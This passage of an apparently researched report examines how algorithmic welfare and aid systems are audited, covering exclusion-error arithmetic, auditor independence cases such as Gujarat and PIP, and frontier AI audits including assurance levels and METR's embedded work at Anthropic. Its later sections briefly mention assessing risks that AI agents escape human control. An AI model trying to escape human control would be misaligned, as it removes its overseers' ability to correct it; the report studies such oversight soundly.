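- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- She reaches a reviewer who has no clear standard to apply.
- She wins, and the organisation corrects nothing.

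An auditor could follow thirty refused claimants through these five points. Reading the agency's appeals policy would mostly cover the third and fourth.

Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, people with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, while people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. As Stewart acknowledges, these figures do not establish that access caused the successes. A single researcher coded all the cases, and counted access as partial if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with a strong case are more likely to manage. Still, the second point on the list deserves more attention than auditors usually give it. A claimant who is told that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation but cannot check whether the department recorded her rent correctly.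 Stewart proposes that people should be able to resubmit their case with one fact changed to see whether the result changes. For fraud models, where this could help people cheat, a licensed representative could run the test for the claimant.

### An invented formula that passes on precision

Auditors most easily measure the wrong thing when they assess model performance and differences between groups. Suppose an aid agency uses a formula to choose which households receive cash in a district where 4,000 of the 10,000 households are in need. Of the 10,000, 8,000 have lived there for years and 2,000 arrived recently after fleeing fighting nearby.

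An auditor could measure the formula's exclusion error, use the impact ratio to compare the two groups' selection rates, or check precision, the share of selected households that are in need. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025) pairs exclusion error with inclusion error, which is the share of selected households that are not in need, or one minus precision.

| | Settled | Newly displaced | All |
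|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| In need | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Selected | 3,400 | 600 | 4,000 |
| Selected and in need | 2,550 | 450 | 3,000 |
| In need but left out | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Exclusion error | 15% | 55% | 25% |
| Selection rate | 42.5% | 30% | 40% |

An auditor who checks precision visits only a sample of the selected households, so the check misses families in need whom the formula left out. These include more than half of the displaced families in need and fewer than one in six of the settled ones. Among the households visited, three-quarters in each group turn out to be in need, so the formula looks reasonably accurate and even-handed, and the auditor passes it. DWP's ratio for correct referrals has the same limitation, because it also covers only the people the model picked.

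The formula could easily go wrong in this way. Researchers at the World Bank found that models for estimating poverty fail after a shock because their inputs, such as housing, possessions and education, barely change when a family's welfare collapses. A teacher who fled last month still has her phone and her degree, so the formula scores her as comfortable. More advanced machine learning does not help, because the inputs don't reflect what happened to her. Adding a question about what her family ate last week might help.

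The impact ratio is 30 ÷ 42.5, or 0.71, which is a warning sign because it is below the benchmark of 0.80 that American regulators set for hiring in 1978. An auditor can calculate it from the agency's lists alone, provided that they record who is displaced. When an agency holds no data on ethnicity, auditors can still test for bias, but they too need some outside source on who belongs to which group. A low ratio does not establish that the formula wrongly left anyone out, because a lower selection rate would have been right if the displaced families had been better off than their neighbours.

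A better ratio would not prove much either. If the agency selected 680 displaced households instead of 600, the ratio would reach 0.80 and meet the benchmark. At the same precision, the formula would still miss 490 of the 1,000 displaced families in need. At a ratio of exactly 1, it would miss about 360.

### Finding the families left out

The auditor still needs to know how many of the rejected households are in need, and the agency does not have that number. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) explains that agencies cannot collect true incomes in their daily work because trustworthy figures cost too much to gather from everyone and applicants have a strong reason to understate what they earn. Agencies use a formula for this reason. Neither queries nor the complete model would give the auditor the number, since both reveal only the formula's result for a family.

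The auditor therefore has to draw a random sample of displaced households, selected and rejected alike, and interview each one at length about what it consumes. To measure an exclusion error of 55% to within 5 percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence, takes:

1.96² × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 380 households in need

Half of the displaced households are in need, so the auditor has to interview about 760 to find 380 that are. This calculation assumes a very large population. If only 1,000 households were in need, about 550 interviews would be enough, though that is still a lot of work in a district with bad roads.

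An auditor with less money could start by interviewing only rejected households. Of the 1,400 displaced households that the formula rejected, 39% are in need, compared with 10% of the 4,600 settled households it rejected. Interviewing 100 households in each group would almost certainly reveal a gap that wide, though it would not measure the gap precisely. A small charity would probably get more for its money from 200 interviews that reveal a serious fault than from a detailed review of its documents.

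The problem is easier for benefits departments, because they can investigate a random sample of claims, as the Swedish agency did. Somebody would also have to reinvestigate a sample of refusals to learn how many honest claimants DWP's staff wrongly refuse an advance.

### A real audit of every stage in Barcelona

Staff at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draw up shortlists for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022 and followed them through seven stages, from the employer's request to the handover of the shortlist.

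An audit of the service's overall hiring result would have missed gaps between men and women in some types of job. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. But in mid-salary jobs, staff shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. The audit would also have missed that people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data.

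The audit could not establish what caused the gaps. TalentClue did not disclose to Barcelona Activa or the auditors how it matches and ranks candidates. Nobody recorded which candidates a search had filtered out, which keywords staff had typed or why they had dropped someone from a shortlist, so even an auditor with the power to demand documents could not recover the staff's reasons. The data also contained no qualifications or work experience, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the candidates. Even the absence of older people may be a result of how the data was cleaned.

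The audit also covered only bias and fairness, as the conditions of its funding required. Galdón-Clavell identified privacy and governance as possible risks and left them for others to assess.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor checked and how much they took on trust. To make this explicit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that build the most capable AI models.

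| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal information; a few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal documents, interviews across the company; months | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
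| AAL-3, high | White-box access and authority to examine anything; several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, including tests of hardware and inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence of a particular danger in three weeks of testing. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. These checks can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not determined fraud. The two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, and only AAL-4 would satisfy a reader who expects the company to cheat whenever it can.

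Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable when they published the levels. AAL-2 still required companies to invest in protecting their secrets and auditors to agree on methods. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and the dates in the table assume large investments. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. Even AAL-1 costs well over what SAFE AI's designers quote for a thorough audit of one aid agency.

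A benefits model should be easier to audit than a frontier model. A department that runs one small fraud model has no large computing centre where it could hide another, and an auditor could rerun all the model's tests on a laptop. Much of what makes AAL-2 difficult for an AI company would be routine here, if the department is willing or the auditor is a state audit office with legal powers.

The Independent Monitoring Authority could have used such levels to tell readers how much of DWP's account of the advances model it had tested and how much it had accepted without testing.

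Brundage and colleagues also describe "abstraction errors", in which an auditor assesses one part correctly but misjudges the whole. One kind, portfolio blindness, occurs when an auditor examines the most visible system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. An example from welfare is the Dutch municipalities that had retired a fraud scorecard but kept another program that used the same calculation. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole.

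Their scheme has a gap for public services. Its four levels grade an auditor's confidence in what a company says and does, and none of the methods listed for them is a survey of people outside the company. An aid agency could give its auditors access to every file and computer, reach the highest level, and still not know that its formula had missed 550 displaced families. An audit report on an aid formula should therefore state both the assurance level and whether anyone visited the households the formula rejected.

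### How mature the methods are

Researchers have designed many more audits than they have carried out. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed what they call system integration audits, which examine how a model works with its data, its users and other systems. Only 58 of 4,259 documents qualified for the review. They take the idea of these audits from aviation, where two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after failures in how software, sensors and pilots worked together.

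About two-thirds of the 58 documents propose or outline a method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, and nearly three-quarters take an internal approach, mainly because outsiders struggle to get access. Together, the documents aim to assess 33 qualities, from accuracy to trust. Some measure only a model's accuracy and present the result as the performance of the entire system. About a third concern healthcare, and only three (5%) concern public services.

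The review appeared in August 2026, but its searches ended in November 2024, so it omits nearly two years of work, including the Barcelona audit. It also covers mostly academic literature in English and would miss firms that audit well but publish nothing. The field may therefore be somewhat more advanced than these figures suggest, but it is unlikely to have changed quickly enough to resemble aviation.

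*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the more complete methods. The auditor identifies everyone involved in the system, from its leaders to the people it affects, and interviews them about each stage of its life cycle. The auditor also collects data, code, models and documents, then uses a grid to rate both the process and its results at each stage, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the entire system one of four grades. The lowest grade means that the auditor did not have enough access to evaluate the system.

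Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that a large public agency was testing to help allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people, including developers, a leader and three staff members who would use the tool. One of those staff members wanted to know what the tool would do to people who needed housing, but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and people struggled to remember decisions from years earlier.

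But the researchers did not collect the tool's data, performance figures or documentation, and they interviewed nobody in need of housing. They could report that a staff member worried about the tool's effects, but not what those effects were. A full audit with so little evidence would presumably have earned the lowest grade on their own scale, for inadequate access. They acknowledge these limits and describe the trial as exploratory. The trial supports the claim that structured interviews can uncover problems in how an agency builds a system, but it offers no evidence about whether the method would detect a bad allocation.

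Kim and colleagues also asked six experts about the method. Most liked it, but one could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to a third party. The experts were doubtful mainly because organisations have little incentive to take part, and improving the method will not change that.

Auditors also disagree about whether they should run tests themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is by Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who work at or with the audit firm BABL AI. It distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the auditor checks the auditee's tests. Lam and colleagues built their procedure on verification, which is cheaper, and they argue that auditors judge other people's tests more impartially than their own. They concede that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping.

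Verification has a further weakness for aid formulas, because it covers only what the auditee chose to measure. If the agency in the invented example had submitted a careful study of precision, a verifier would have found it sound. Verification could still work if the criteria required the agency to survey the households it rejected. The verifier would then recheck perhaps fifty interviews instead of conducting hundreds.

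State audit offices have begun to pool their methods. Britain's National Audit Office and its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have produced a catalogue for auditing government AI, which covers governance, data quality, model development, testing, change control and live operation. Shared expectations should help most with two common obstacles, poor documentation and missing system logs. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, name these among the main reasons why AI is hard to audit, and explain that developers often regard such records as optional. If public bodies know which records an auditor will request, they can start keeping them now.

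### Why findings expire

An audit describes a system only during the weeks when the auditor examined it. In Barcelona, the gap between the rates at which staff shortlisted men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although nobody had recorded any retraining or deliberate correction. Shortlisting became about half as common for everyone over the same period, which alone would have roughly halved the gap. The rest of the change has no known cause. Auditors using the same method in 2017 and 2022 could have reached opposite but correct conclusions about the same service.

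An audit finding can go out of date when the system changes, because the auditor tested a version that the agency no longer uses. The agency might move a cut-off or connect a new source of data, or the supplier might update the software, as happened to the aid organisation whose chatbot turned into an AI system. These changes may leave the model itself the same.

An audit finding can also expire because the world changes. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) used national surveys from six low- and middle-income countries to study when an agency needs to update a model that predicts poverty. They identified the ageing of proxy means tests as an important weakness. Prices and livelihoods shift, so an old formula gives the wrong weight to an indicator such as a metal roof. Families change too, and an old record may still list a wage earner who has died.

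Suppose that after the audit, another 2,000 displaced households arrive in the invented district with the same needs as the first, and that the agency pays everyone the formula selects. The number of families in need rises to 5,000, and the formula misses 1,550 of them. The overall exclusion error increases from 25% to 31%, even though the formula has not changed and treats each group exactly as before.

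Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. For the invented formula, the auditor might write that the result is valid for a year, unless the supplier updates the software or displaced families come to make up more than a quarter of the district before then. Slow-changing things such as governance could be checked thoroughly once or twice a year. A major change would trigger a review, and software would monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously.

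This makes monitoring after launch one of the more valuable layers to audit. An auditor who visits every two years cannot catch most problems, but can establish whether the agency would catch them. The best evidence is how the agency handled an earlier warning sign. If complaints from one camp doubled last spring, the auditor can find out who noticed, how long it took and what they changed. Automatic monitoring has a limit in aid, however. Software can track how many displaced households the formula selects each week, but someone has to visit the rejected households and ask how they are living.

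### Choices that testing cannot settle

Suppose the agency responds to the audit by trying a second formula, which also selects 4,000 households and reaches 3,000 of the 4,000 in need.

| | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Settled households selected (in need) | 3,400 (2,550) | 3,000 (2,300) |
| Displaced households selected (in need) | 600 (450) | 1,000 (700) |
| Exclusion error, settled | 15% | 23% |
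| Exclusion error, displaced | 55% | 30% |
| Precision, settled | 75% | 77% |
| Precision, displaced | 75% | 70% |

The second formula spreads the mistakes more evenly, but 250 settled families in need lose their aid to 250 displaced families. Many people would prefer this formula, but a mayor whose voters are all settled might not, and could point out that it is now less precise for displaced families. More testing would make these percentages more exact, but people could still disagree about which formula to use.

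Using a numerical benchmark still involves the choice. The second formula selects 37.5% of settled households and 50% of displaced ones, which is exactly the share of each group that is in need. The impact ratio for settled households is therefore 0.75, and the formula fails the 0.80 benchmark because its selection rates match the rates of need.

*Predicting Poverty* (2025) treats exclusion error as clearly more important than inclusion error for fighting poverty, but accepts that inclusion error matters when budgets are tight and that how to weigh the two is a matter of preference. Lam and colleagues require audit criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from the evidence, and no criterion for these errors can do that until someone has chosen a weighting. If no one has, the auditor should report that and not quietly choose one.

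Even the definition of need is partly a choice, and it affects the measured error rates. In *AllotNet* (2026), a model ranked households from a 2019 survey in Cox's Bazar, the district of Bangladesh that hosts most Rohingya refugees, and selected the top 15%. *AllotNet* compared this list with two definitions of need. Under a combined index of food insecurity, 105 households were in need. The list missed 43% of them, and 88% of the households it selected were not in need. Under a low score for food consumption alone, 538 households were in need. The list missed 51% of them, and 48% of the households it selected were not in need. An agency could therefore choose the first definition to report missing a smaller share of households in need, or the second to report selecting fewer households that were not in need.

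Some researchers let the community define need. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) treats the households that communities in Burkina Faso and Indonesia selected as the truly poor ones, and scores each statistical method by how many of these it misses. This approach uses local knowledge of who is struggling, but if a village committee leaves out a widow because it dislikes her, selecting her counts as an error.

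## Whether auditors stay independent of the organisations they audit

An aid agency that can choose its own definition of need will tend to choose a convenient one, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason not to object. Even without a bribe, the auditor might accept a narrow scope, interpret a borderline figure in the agency's favour, or drop an awkward paragraph from the report.

### Four channels of influence

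An organisation can influence its auditor by paying the fee, choosing the auditor, deciding what the auditor may examine and controlling what the public reads.

| Channel | What the auditee can do | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Take its business elsewhere after a bad report | Pooled fees: a common fund pays every auditor at a fixed rate |
| Selection | Shop around for a lenient auditor | Random assignment; rotation, which replaces the auditor after a set number of years |
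| Scope and access | Leave out its worst system or withhold records | A legal right of access; re-checks, in which a second team repeats part of the audit |
| Publication | Block, delay or cut the report | Limits on redaction; a full copy for a regulator or parliament |

A public overseer of auditors can help with all four by inspecting a sample of audits and punishing firms that did them badly. Brundage and colleagues would also make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for easier terms, and impose a waiting period on anyone who moves between an AI company and its auditor, in either direction.

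Some arithmetic shows how the remedies work together. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of £20,000 a year from a benefits department and hopes for five more years of work, worth £100,000. If an unfavourable report would add 50 percentage points to the chance of losing the client, honesty costs the firm £50,000 on average. Leniency costs it:

expected cost = chance of a re-check × chance that the re-check finds the fault × penalty

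Without re-checks, an audit firm risks no penalty for being lenient. If somebody re-checks one audit in five and always finds the fault, the penalty has to exceed £250,000 to make honesty more profitable than leniency. But if the department neither chooses nor pays the firm, the firm loses no money by being honest, and a small penalty is enough.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence comes from a two-year field experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

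Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose an auditor certified by the regulator, agreed a fee and paid it. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported the readings to the regulator, which could close a plant that broke the limits.

The researchers took 473 plants and put a random 233 of them under new rules:

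- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- A separate technical team re-measured pollution at a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the re-checks earned more.

The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors, and these audits were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, so some auditors had probably written down a passing number without measuring anything.

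Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some firms audited plants under both the old and the new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The false reports therefore did not come only from a few dishonest firms that stricter certification might have kept out.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut back. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report, since the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. In 2015 the regulator wrote random assignment into its audit rules.

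### From smokestacks to scores

The finding about certification applies most directly to AI. Every auditor in Gujarat had the regulator's approval, but that approval did not keep them honest while the plants paid them. A UKAS-accredited firm has a similar incentive when a department pays it to audit a fraud model, although UKAS at least observes some of the firm's audits.

Re-checks can also work for AI audits where the auditor measures something that a second team can measure again. Suppose an auditor interviews 200 households that an aid formula rejected and reports that 10% are in need. A second team that revisits 40 of them should find about four in need if the auditor was right, but about 16 if the true share is 40%. The team would have to go back within weeks, before the families' circumstances changed. A fraud model is easier to re-check, because somebody else can rerun it on the same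 data. But a second team cannot determine by measurement whether a gap between two groups is acceptable, because benefits systems mostly lack legal limits like those that Gujarat's auditors could apply.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could sample chimney emissions, but few firms understand both machine learning and benefits law, so a government choosing among them at random might keep selecting the same ones.

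The reduction in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI audits. Plants cleaned up because an honest report could lead to closure. After an honest but unfavourable report, a benefits department may face only a difficult hearing in parliament, and an aid agency may face less.

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of each cannot be separated. It is therefore not evidence for rotating auditors while the audited department still chooses and pays them.

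### PIP and its notified body

The breast implant maker PIP chose TÜV Rheinland as its notified body and paid for its approval. TÜV Rheinland was a well-known firm and its fee was not small, but it still missed the industrial silicone in PIP's implants.

TÜV Rheinland's access to PIP was poor. It visited eight times from 1998 to 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. The claimant, a German woman who had received PIP implants, argued that the company's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. The US Food and Drug Administration, which PIP had not chosen and could not replace, inspected the company in 2000 and then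 warned it about faults in how it made its saline implants.

About 300,000 women had received PIP implants by the time the fraud came to light. A court sentenced Mas to four years in prison. The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or inspect records, though they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

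The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices tightened the rules by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. It also says a lead auditor should not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. To stop manufacturers from shopping around, it bars them from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to tell a new body if they withdrew an application elsewhere.

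Lawmakers fixed the problems with auditors' access and made some changes to how auditors are selected, but manufacturers still choose and pay their auditors. The AI Act keeps this arrangement by letting a developer that needs a notified body choose any that member states have designated for its type of system.

### The overseer of American auditors

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for the audit in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. An Andersen partner who upset Enron's managers over the audit risked losing both the audit and the other work.

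Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation, and the financial regulator, the SEC, appoints its members. It is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, so an audit firm can't punish it by withholding fees. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, read the working papers and publish the main faults they find. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

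The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made lead partners hand over to someone else after five years. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays for the audit.

The board began inspecting auditors at different times, and *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used this to compare companies before and after their auditors were inspected. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the reported earnings more.

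PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower. Overseers can be compromised too. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, and the SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not become law.

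Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for the most capable AI models. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would presumably be supervised by the new body. Their willingness to be supervised could make the proposal more credible, but established auditors can also benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

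Most countries would have too few audits of benefits systems to justify a separate board to inspect them. A state audit office could instead re-run a sample of the audits each year.

### Audits that platforms buy under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act has required audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, since 2023. The platform commissions an audit every year at its own expense. It also chooses the auditor, but the act restricts whom it may choose:

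- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards.
- The same firm may not audit the platform for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

The rules on access and publication are stronger. A platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and answer questions. It must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but must send the full text to the European Commission and the national regulator, with reasons for each removal. Unless the opinion is wholly positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

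A platform can therefore hide a finding from its users but not from the regulator. The Commission also investigates platforms itself, so it may later find a serious breach that an auditor overlooked, and it can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. These investigations resemble Gujarat's re-checks, though the Commission doesn't have to repeat a random sample of audits.

The criteria are weaker. The act obliges platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights, but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, and platforms supply their own benchmarks for judging whether they comply. Ten years is also a long time to keep one auditor. The act doesn't apply to benefits departments or aid agencies, but either could adopt its publication rule now.

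### METR at Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, and refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free computing credit ("tokens") from AI companies for its tests. METR does not present itself as an auditor, but the terms it works under are among the best documented in AI.

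Payment is only one of the four channels, and METR needs the companies for access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The three without company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

METR has acknowledged that its dependence on the companies it assesses affected its work. In February and March 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information or leave the exercise silently. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR also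 sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments need clearer rules on disclosure.

The worst of these terms is that a company that disliked what METR was finding could have withdrawn without readers ever knowing it had taken part.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees work with Anthropic's internal tools and that the company cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports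 that Anthropic supplies the equipment and workspace and can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

| METR's work in 2026 | Could a company block publication? | Redaction | Disclosure to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of four companies, February to March | No, but it could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | Only redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
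| Review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment | Yes | Any part; Anthropic made none | The terms, and the fact that Anthropic had cut nothing |
| Review of the same report on automated research, November | No, under the terms announced in October | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

The second row describes an older contract. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto themselves in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and expected different terms in future.

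The November work is the better test of the new arrangement. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The public could therefore read METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but could not see most of the material that would have let others check it.

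METR has published disagreements with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

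Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has and partly because the two groups know each other too well. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

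Gyges is right that METR has no legal power over Anthropic, so Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners is too generous, since a bank can't expel its examiners. But Gyges goes too far in flatly denying METR's independence, because METR has published findings that Anthropic would presumably rather have avoided. Anthropic also announced the arrangement so publicly that outsiders would notice if it expelled METR now, which gives METR some protection as long as people keep paying attention.

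Public services should copy METR's redaction statement. In a short statement of this kind, the Independent Monitoring Authority could have told readers which of its conclusions about DWP's advances model rested on classified evidence. Brundage and colleagues go further and suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should receive the unredacted report. For a benefits model, the equivalent recipients would be a parliamentary committee or the state audit office.

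### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Having four assessors helps because OpenAI would find it harder to discredit or exclude all of them. But if each agrees its scope separately with OpenAI, all four may leave out the same risk, and none would be accountable for the omission. Delaying a report can also matter as much as redacting it, because few people will act on a report about a model that has already been replaced.

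Most independence rules do not cover auditors that are partly owned by a competitor of the organisation they audit. Goodfire, for example, raised money in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic, so it would have this conflict if it audited Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. A ban on auditors owning shares in the organisations they audit would not prevent this. The same conflict could arise in welfare if a software supplier owned part of the firm that audits a rival's fraud model.

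Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, the consultancy that helped build Rotterdam's welfare fraud model. Anthropic gives these evaluators less access and less freedom to publish than it gives METR. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to sell services based on Anthropic's models to other businesses. Accenture may assess those models fairly, but an accounting firm would have trouble auditing so close a business partner under the rules that followed Enron.

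### What the White House accord leaves open

Outside audits are about to become standard among American AI companies, at least formally. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four voluntary steps include internal and external reviews, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

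The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to form internal safety teams and announce a plan for technical controls by that date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. There is also no deadline for publishing an audit report.

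A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the promise also leaves out who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, then tests them within a narrow scope and reports that they work.

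Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and recommends accreditation where appropriate. Another professional auditor also calls for rules in the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to its summary, a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". Both have a commercial interest in rules that would favour established firms over cheap newcomers, and perhaps over non-profits such as METR. The rules they propose therefore need close scrutiny, but anyone who reads the commitments can see the gaps.

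In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or falsify. Cotra argues that even a perfectly independent auditor would therefore have to rely on personal judgement, so the companies should make the evidence itself public. The objection has less force for a model used in a benefits system, where error rates are well understood.

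The accord concerns companies that develop AI, not the public bodies that use it. If a welfare office built an assistant on one of these companies' models, an audit under the accord would not examine how the office treated claimants.

### Private firms, state offices and a pooled humanitarian body

| Channel | Private firm | State audit office | Pooled humanitarian body |
|---|---|---|---|
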